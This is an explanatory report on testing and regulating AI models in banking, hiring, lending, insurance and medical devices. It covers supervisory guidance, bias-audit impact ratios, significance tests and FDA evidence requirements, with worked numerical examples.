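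Under E-23, someone independent of the developers, either internal or an objective third party, should review a new model's concept, data and performance and recommend whether to approve it. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if there are safeguards or the people responsible for the model justify its use. Before the model goes live, the institution should, where applicable, check that the development data are consistent with the data in the production system and test that the model works there as expected. The bank in the example could run 1,000 applications through both the developers' code and the live system and compare the scores. This would catch a live feed that supplies monthly income to a model fitted to annual income, an error that no test on the development file can find. Clauses like these are fairly easy to turn into automated tests.

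Canadian institutions asked for leniency on models they buy, and mostly didn't get it. In the letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the regulator refused a grace period for validating vendors' updates after deployment, though an institution may have an exceptions policy that permits limited, specific uses before validation is complete. OSFI also declined to make allowances for vendors that refuse to share documentation, so institutions are responsible for getting what they need. A bank should negotiate advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, because a vendor that changes its model every month without notice would make compliance very difficult.

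*SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms, but only if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The National Law Review summarises two of its five principles as calling for regular testing during development and for independent validation that challenges both the development and the use of a model. Deloitte's *From principle to practice* notes that the statement doesn't specifically mention AI and advises banks to apply it in full to any AI model that meets its definition of a model. Banks are responsible for the models they buy, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) suggests only that vendors may find the statement useful for understanding what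 their customers must meet.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines specifically about AI on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that institutions can match their controls to the risk. Requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

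Pre-deployment testing probably belongs to the second stage. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists evaluation and testing among the life-cycle controls in the 2025 proposal, along with data management, fairness and human oversight. An institution is also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide for its services (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

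| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SR 26-2 | Guideline E-23 | SS1/23 | AI risk management guidelines |
| Applies from | 17 April 2026 | 1 May 2027 | 17 May 2024 | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| Institutions | Mainly banks above $30 billion | All federally regulated financial institutions | Firms with permission to use their own capital models | All financial institutions |
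| Generative AI | Outside scope | Included | No specific mention | Included |
| Before deployment | Validation, with urgent exceptions | Independent review, approval and production tests | Development testing and independent validation | Evaluation and testing, in the 2025 proposal |
| Bought models | Bank validates or hires someone to do it | Validation in line with risk; no grace period | Bank's own framework applies | Institution stays accountable |

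### Generative AI in US banks since April 2026

When the US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, they told banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. They also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk management that would consider banks' use of AI, but there was no sign of the request by early December 2026.

By June 2026, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

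The most substantial federal document is OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order. The agency intends the framework mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It asks examiners to give the consequences of a failure, how far the system can act by itself, and how closely people supervise it more weight than technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). The simple agent would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2.

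The OCC's framework has a section on testing, but it doesn't require banks to test. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document a system's purpose and limits before deployment and "may" assess each use at that point. The firm also says the framework creates no new expectations for banks, though it gives them a good idea of what an examiner could ask. The framework is addressed only to OCC examiners, so it doesn't fill the gap for banks that the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises.

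SR 26-2 can cover one part of a product and not another. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to a regression that predicts default. The regression is a model under SR 26-2, but the language model is outside the guidance. A careful validator would still test the extracted figures, because SR 26-2 treats the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk. The validator could, for example, compare several hundred of them with figures that staff read from the same payslips. The guidance is less clear about a language model that a bank has adapted to produce the default probability itself. This is a generative model making a quantitative estimate, and the guidance doesn't define "generative" precisely enough to settle whether it is covered.

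### The dispute over the 2026 change

Supporters of the new guidance think it corrects rules that had become too heavy. The OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. There is some evidence that banks had read the old guidance too strictly. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible and based on principles, with a narrower definition of a model. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has similarly argued that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology.

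Critics worry most about what the agencies left out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must work out many of the problems of AI, especially agentic AI, themselves. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited risks from AI in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

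Others think existing powers are enough if examiners and banks use them. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools for making sure banks' AI operates safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reminds banks that they must address the risks of generative AI even without definitive guidance.

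SR 11-7 was also supervisory guidance, without the force of a statute, so banks have lost less of a firm standard than it may appear. But guidance can still influence a bank's decisions. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a profitable product could warn that examiners would object if the bank skipped validation. That warning carries less weight now that the agencies have promised not to criticise non-compliance alone. They can still act against unsafe practices, but these may be hard to prove before losses appear.

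Proportionality is a strong argument for lighter validation of simple or unimportant models, where a full validation can cost more than the errors it would prevent. It is a much weaker argument for leaving out generative AI. OSFI faced the same fast-changing technology and applied its principles to every type of algorithm, while letting institutions give a low rating to low-risk uses such as summarising documents. The US agencies could have done the same. Banks would still have needed a way to test generative AI, because outcomes analysis works best when a model produces a number that the bank can later compare with an event. A US bank with a branch in Canada will have to work out a method anyway, because E-23 also covers foreign bank branches.

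## Testing hiring, lending and insurance tools for unequal outcomes

A hiring tool can predict job performance fairly well and still unintentionally reject Black applicants far more often than white ones. US law calls this *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It is distinct from *disparate treatment*, which means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Deleting the race column from the data doesn't prevent disparate impact, because addresses, schools and gaps in employment carry some of the same information. Detecting it requires counting outcomes by group. New York City makes employers publish such a count before they use certain hiring tools.

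### New York City's bias audit, step by step

New York City's Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out most of the details.

The employer first works out whether the law covers its tool. It does if the tool uses statistical or machine-learning methods to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a CV ranking counts for 60% of the decision, but not if the ranking counts for 30% and the interview for 40%.

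The employer then needs an auditor who had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The *impact ratio* of group $g$ is its selection rate $r_g$ divided by the highest rate of any group:

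$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}$$

In the rule's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and report the group's size and rate.

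The data should normally come from real use of the tool. An employer that has never used it can rely on other employers' data. An auditor can use test data, which may be artificial, if there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the rates and ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

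The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. In another of the rule's examples, a "culture fit" score produces a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule would still let the employer use the tool, though other discrimination laws continue to apply.

Suppose the Singapore company with the CV-ranking product finds a New York customer that wants to start using it on 1 February 2027. The customer needs an audit dated no earlier than February 2026 and has to notify candidates by mid-January. If the vendor's existing clients are all in Asia, they probably don't record applicants by US racial categories, so the auditor may have to use test data.

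### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The *four-fifths rule* sets a threshold for the impact ratio. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Even when the ratio is low, an employer can defend the practice in court by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can respond that a less harmful alternative was available.

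The ratio ignores sample size, so testers also use a significance test. The table shows results for two imaginary employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 120 of 400 (30%) | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) |
| Women selected | 22 of 100 (22%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the ratio | 0.49 to 1.09 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
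| p-value | 0.11 | 0.000003 |

The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool actually selects men and women at the same underlying rate. To calculate it, the tester divides the gap by its standard error, using the overall selection rate $\bar p$:

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

For the small employer, $\bar p$ is 142/500, or 0.284, and the standard error is about 0.050. The gap of 0.08 is 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 11% of such samples. For the large employer, the gap of 0.03 is 4.7 standard errors.

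The impact ratio measures how large the difference is, and the p-value measures how easily chance could have produced it. The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its data are compatible with both no difference and a ratio of 0.5, so it needs more data before it can draw a conclusion. If it had four times as many applicants and the rates stayed the same, the p-value would fall to about 0.0015. The large employer passes the four-fifths rule but almost certainly has a real difference, and 300 more women would have advanced if their rate had matched the men's. It should find out which part of the tool causes the gap. Under the federal guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

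Neither measure shows whether the tool selects people who are good at the job, or whether the difference is justified.

A full New York audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Some of these groups are small. In the rule's first example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Each ratio also compares a group with the group that has the highest rate, which may be high partly by chance. With this many comparisons, even a tool that treats everyone alike will often produce at least one ratio below 0.8.

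### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. In October and November 2023, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not be using a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, because it came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates.

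Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers were withholding bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published low ratio could help a claimant win a much larger lawsuit.

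Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits published in 44 reports. Of the audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies count different things. An audit can have more than 20 ratios, so half of all audits can contain a low one even if low ratios are rare.

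New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

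The department now has more capacity to do this. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has gained staff, funding and a data analysis division, and its commissioner has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### What an impact ratio can hide

An employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The first selects 400 men and 240 women, so the ratio of the female selection rate to the male rate is 0.60. The second selects 300 men and 450 women. The pooled rates are 35% for men and 34.5% for women, a ratio of 0.99, and both employers could post that figure. Combining different jobs within one company can hide disparities in the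 same way. Dunham (2026) describes a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

Pooling is still useful because a small employer may never have enough applicants for a meaningful test, and a new customer has no data. An auditor could keep this benefit by reporting the pooled result alongside separate results for each large employer and type of job.

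The rule can also miss unequal outcomes from scoring tools, because it compares groups at the median and many employers advance only the top few candidates. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 10 in the first group and 8 in the second. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only people who score above 70, it interviews 2.3% of the first group and 0.6% of the second, a ratio of about 0.27. A tester who knows the real cut-off should calculate the ratio there as well.

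The rule also doesn't say whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. If recruiters tend to override the tool for some groups, an audit of the tool's rankings will miss those overrides.

Test data can be worse than pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results provided no information about the tool.

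The most common problem is missing demographic data, which affected 83% of the audits. Many applicants decline to give their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants known to be Black, or 30%, and the best-performing group has a rate of 32%. Dividing 30% by 32% gives a ratio of 0.94. Another 100 applicants gave no race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate would be 60 of 300, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.63. If all of them were Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.67.

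Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor can narrow these bounds by checking the tool's records for how many of the unknown applicants it selected. If it selected 30 of the 100, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 60/270 and the highest is 90/230, so the ratio lies between 0.69 and 1.22 (holding the best group's rate fixed). New York doesn't require employers to publish the number of unknown applicants selected. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit report should contain and argues that including them would take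 little extra work, since in the cases it studied the auditors had already calculated the missing figure.

Audit firms have also found the law's minimum tests inadequate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to run the tests for their firm, Eticas.ai. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists data reliability and the impact ratio itself among the problems they met.

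Adding a pass mark to the law would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.33 and continuing to use the tool. But a fixed mark of 0.8 for every group would fail many tools by chance, and it would give employers a stronger reason to hide results or argue that their tools aren't covered. It could also push them to adjust scores by race, which federal employment law forbids. A better design would treat a low and statistically significant ratio as a reason to investigate, and require the employer to record what it found and changed. The regulator would still need to be able to find the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit them to a central public archive.

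### Federal employment law in 2026 and California's rules

The federal government is withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, was unconstitutional. The opinion covers the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The department argues that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

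Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the opinion doesn't change that statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that employers can still face liability because the opinion lacks the force of law. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The EEOC has since submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the four-fifths rule disappears from federal guidance, testers can still use the calculation, but they will have less official support for 0.8 as a threshold.

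On 8 December 2026 the agency also voted to end a 60-year-old requirement that large employers report the make-up of their workforce, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). New York City's rule takes its racial and sex categories from the form employers used for this reporting, so the city may have to write its own list.

California's Civil Rights Council amended the state's employment regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to cover automated decision systems, including software that only helps a person decide. The regulations make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, though they don't require employers to test. A court or agency can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded.

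An employer therefore can't defend itself just by producing a certificate. Suppose it tested a video-interview tool in March, found a ratio of 0.68 for applicants over 50, and changed nothing before rejecting a 56-year-old in September. The test may help the claimant. If the employer had removed the feature responsible and tested again, the record would help its defence. California also protects age and disability, which a New York City audit leaves out, so passing that audit covers only part of the risk. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance in the state as increasingly complex.

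### Fair-lending tests

Lenders usually have even less demographic data than employers. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants about race. Many lenders estimate it from surnames and addresses, using census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood. The result is a probability, such as a 70% chance that an applicant is Hispanic.

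Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If one person in five in each estimated group belongs to the other, the lender will measure approval rates of 76% and 64%, a ratio of 0.84. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to approval. If the method mainly identifies Black applicants who live in poorer, mostly Black areas, it can exaggerate the gap instead. A lender can check its method on mortgage applications, for which it often has the race the applicant reported.

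Some people object to any guess about an individual's race, and New York City tells employers not to use inferred demographics in the bias audits it requires. Without such estimates, though, lending tools often go untested for racial disparities. A lender can reduce the harm by using the estimates only for group totals and withholding them from loan officers and the scoring model.

The tester also has to choose the right outcome to compare. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, but the lender refuses the second group twice as often. For loans that most applicants get, the refusal rate is more informative.

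When a disparity appears, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory model. The lender might refit the model several times, leaving out a different input each time, and record the accuracy and approval ratio of each version. If dropping the applicant's college raises the ratio from 0.76 to 0.85 and lowers the AUC from 0.780 to 0.778, the case for keeping that input is weak.

Federal rules on disparate impact in lending have been loosening, as have those on employment. A presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that July the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to amend its version of Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. A lender should check the current text of Regulation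 B before deciding how much to test.

Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overrule that decision. States can also act. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. A national lender that stopped testing because of the federal changes would take a considerable risk.

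### Insurance rules

Insurers base premiums on expected cost, so a difference in average premiums between groups isn't necessarily unlawful. But it is hard to tell how much of the difference reflects cost. Colorado addressed this problem in a 2021 statute, separate from its general AI law, that covers algorithms and external consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits. Under the statute, using them is unfair if they correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds their reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

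Suppose a car insurer's model charges one group 12% more on average, and that group's claims cost 4% more. The insurer has to explain the remaining eight percentage points. A simple impact ratio wouldn't separate the part of the gap that matches higher claims from the part that doesn't, so the tester has to compare premiums with claims within each group.

Colorado's governance regulation has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a 2023 draft for life insurers was more specific. Insurers would estimate race from names and addresses, then investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically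 significant. Neither employer in the earlier table would have met both conditions, because the small one's eight-point gap wasn't significant and the large one's significant gap was only three points. Requiring both conditions avoids false alarms, but a real three-point gap wouldn't trigger further investigation, however many people it affected.

Most other states rely on softer measures. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for managing AI that includes validation and testing for unfair discrimination in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't specify a metric or pass mark. The commissioners have also developed an evaluation tool, which they planned to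 pilot with several states in 2026. It is a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about where they use AI, how they govern it, and which data and high-risk models are involved, and it doesn't include tests of the models themselves.

New York State is more specific. In a July 2024 circular, its financial regulator lists statistical measures that insurers can use, including the impact ratio, and expects an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect to look for a less discriminatory alternative. An insurer operating in both New York and Colorado could run one set of tests for both states if it keeps the claims data needed to show how much of each difference reflects the cost of claims.

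## Testing a medical device that contains AI

A company that makes a medical device usually has to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it works before selling it, whereas a US lender can start using a new scoring tool without asking a regulator first. Software can be a medical device by itself. For example, a company would need the FDA's agreement before selling hospitals software that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors who have no radiologist on duty at night.

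### Three routes to market

How the FDA reviews a device depends on how risky it is and whether a similar one already exists. Many of the lowest-risk devices need no FDA review.

A device can get *510(k) clearance* if it is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and the new device's technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate doesn't have to contain AI, according to FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Because the new device is judged against the predicate, a mediocre predicate makes the test easier to pass.

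*De Novo classification* is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The company must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, usually with *special controls*, which are requirements that every later device of that type must meet. The wrist-fracture software OsteoDetect took this route in 2018. Its maker, Imagen, tested it alone on 1,000 X-ray images and had 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without it. The company in the example can now seek 510(k) clearance with a product like OsteoDetect as its predicate. The special controls still require the company to test whether its software helps readers and to report how well the software performs alone.

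*Premarket approval* (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices, such as software that controls an implant keeping a patient alive. The company must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate (a similar device already legally on the market), and normally needs clinical studies. The FDA can also require the company to monitor the device's performance after launch as a condition of approval.

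None of these routes has a general pass mark for AI. The company proposes a performance goal and justifies it on clinical grounds, for example with published studies, and FDA reviewers decide whether to accept the goal.

### What the company has to test

The draft guidance applies to all three routes. It isn't binding, but it is the best available indication of what a reviewer will look for.

The company first needs test data that its developers have never used. The FDA says these data should generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If most of the fracture images in the training data came from one hospital's portable X-ray machine, the software may have learned to recognise the machine instead of fractures, and testing it on more images from that hospital would not reveal the mistake.

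Each X-ray then needs a correct answer, or *reference standard*, which the FDA defines as the best available representation of the patient's true condition. The company might have three radiologists read each image independently, without seeing the software's output, and use the majority view. It should report how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 15% of the images, some of the errors counted against the software may be the radiologists' mistakes.

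The main results are *sensitivity*, the share of real fractures the software marks, and *specificity*, the share of unbroken wrists it correctly leaves unmarked. The company can nearly always raise one by lowering the other, so it should fix the software's threshold for marking a fracture before the test. Neither figure shows how often a mark is right, because that also depends on how common fractures are. If both are 90% and 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, the software marks 180 fractures and 80 unbroken wrists, so 69% of its marks are correct. If only 20 patients have a fracture, about 16% of its marks are correct.

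Good overall results can hide poor results in one group. The FDA generally recommends breaking results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other things. Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 fractures overall, but only 15 of the 20 in children. Its observed sensitivity for children is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. That interval is too wide to establish whether the software is safe for children. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a company needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. The company could test more children or limit the product to adults.

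The main evidence for imaging software that helps clinicians make decisions is typically a *reader study*, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software. For example, twenty emergency doctors might each read 200 X-rays unaided, then read them again with the software several weeks later, when they have mostly forgotten the images. Software that finds 90% of fractures by itself may add little if the doctors already find the same ones, or if they have learned to ignore it because it often marks fractures that aren't there.

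Sensitivity figures can also mislead when software rejects poor images. Suppose it rejects 10 of 100 X-rays with fractures and finds the fracture in 82 of the other 90. The company could report a sensitivity of 91%, but the figure is 82% if every rejected image counts as a miss. The rejected images may well be the hard ones, so the FDA recommends calculating this worst case.

Before the study begins, the company should write down the whole plan, including the sample size, statistical methods and criteria for success. It shouldn't adjust the model after seeing the test results.

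### Why 45 out of 50 fails and 90 out of 100 passes

Suppose the company has to show that sensitivity is above 80%. According to the draft guidance, comparing only the measured sensitivity with 80% is generally not acceptable as the primary analysis. The company can instead compare the lower end of a 95% confidence interval with 80%.

The *Wilson interval* is more reliable than the simple formula for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases, with $z=1.96$, its lower end is

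$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the software finds 45 of 50 fractures, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 78.6% and the device fails. If it finds 90 of 100, the lower end is 82.6% and the device passes, although the observed sensitivity is 90% both times.

| | 50 fractures | 100 fractures | 200 fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
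| Wilson interval if the software finds 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| Fewest it must find to pass | 46 | 88 | 172 |
| Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% | 43% | 80% | 97% |

The last row matters most for planning the study. With 50 fractures, a device that really finds 90% of fractures is more likely to fail than to pass. Trials commonly aim for at least an 80% chance of success, which here takes about 100 fractures. If one patient in five has a fracture, the company needs X-rays from about 500 patients. For a disease that affects one patient in 100, it would need about 10,000, so companies often add positive cases from archives. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but it makes the share of marks that are correct look too high unless the company adjusts for the real frequency of the disease.

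Whether a device passes can also depend on the formula used to calculate the interval. The simple formula used earlier for the loan tool puts the lower end for 45 out of 50 at 81.7%, which would be a pass. A company that chose its formula after seeing the data could therefore turn a fail into a pass.

These figures assume one fracture per patient, since several X-rays of the same patient aren't independent cases.

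### Which guidance is draft and which is final

Like the bank supervisors' guidance, FDA guidance isn't binding even when final. A draft carries less weight because the agency may still revise it.

| Subject | Latest document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled device software | January 2025 guidance | Draft |
| Planned changes to AI devices | August 2025 guidance | Final |
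| Clinical decision support | January 2026 guidance | Final |
| Generative AI devices | August 2026 discussion paper | Neither draft nor final guidance |

The FDA has made finishing the first document and drafting guidance on generative AI top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In the previous year's plan, the FDA had put the first document on its second-tier list.

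The guidance on clinical decision support concerns whether some software is a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the FDA's device rules if those professionals can independently review the reasons for each recommendation. A program that lists the drugs a published guideline recommends, and shows the relevant passage, could therefore need no FDA review. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the wrist product is a device even if it shows the reasons for its results.

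There is no settled test for generative AI in medical devices. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August and took comments until 19 October. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that the paper doesn't set out what evidence the FDA expects in future submissions. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

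Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, the amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A program that drafts a summary for a radiologist would need less evidence than one that tells a patient to stay at home. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an approach modelled on how hospitals check clinicians' credentials. The company would first run many non-clinical tests on the product as deployed, covering ten elements, and then confirm the results in clinical use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that sample sizes and endpoints are still open questions.

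Many of these products will be built around a general-purpose model from another company. According to Covington's law firm alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device. The underlying model's high score on a medical exam would therefore not be enough. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if monitoring afterwards were strong. That could bring useful products to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Monitoring would protect later patients only if somebody checked the software's answers against what happened to earlier ones.

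### Changing a device without a new submission

A company that significantly changes a device normally needs new permission from the FDA. This is awkward for AI because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, as part of its decision on the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

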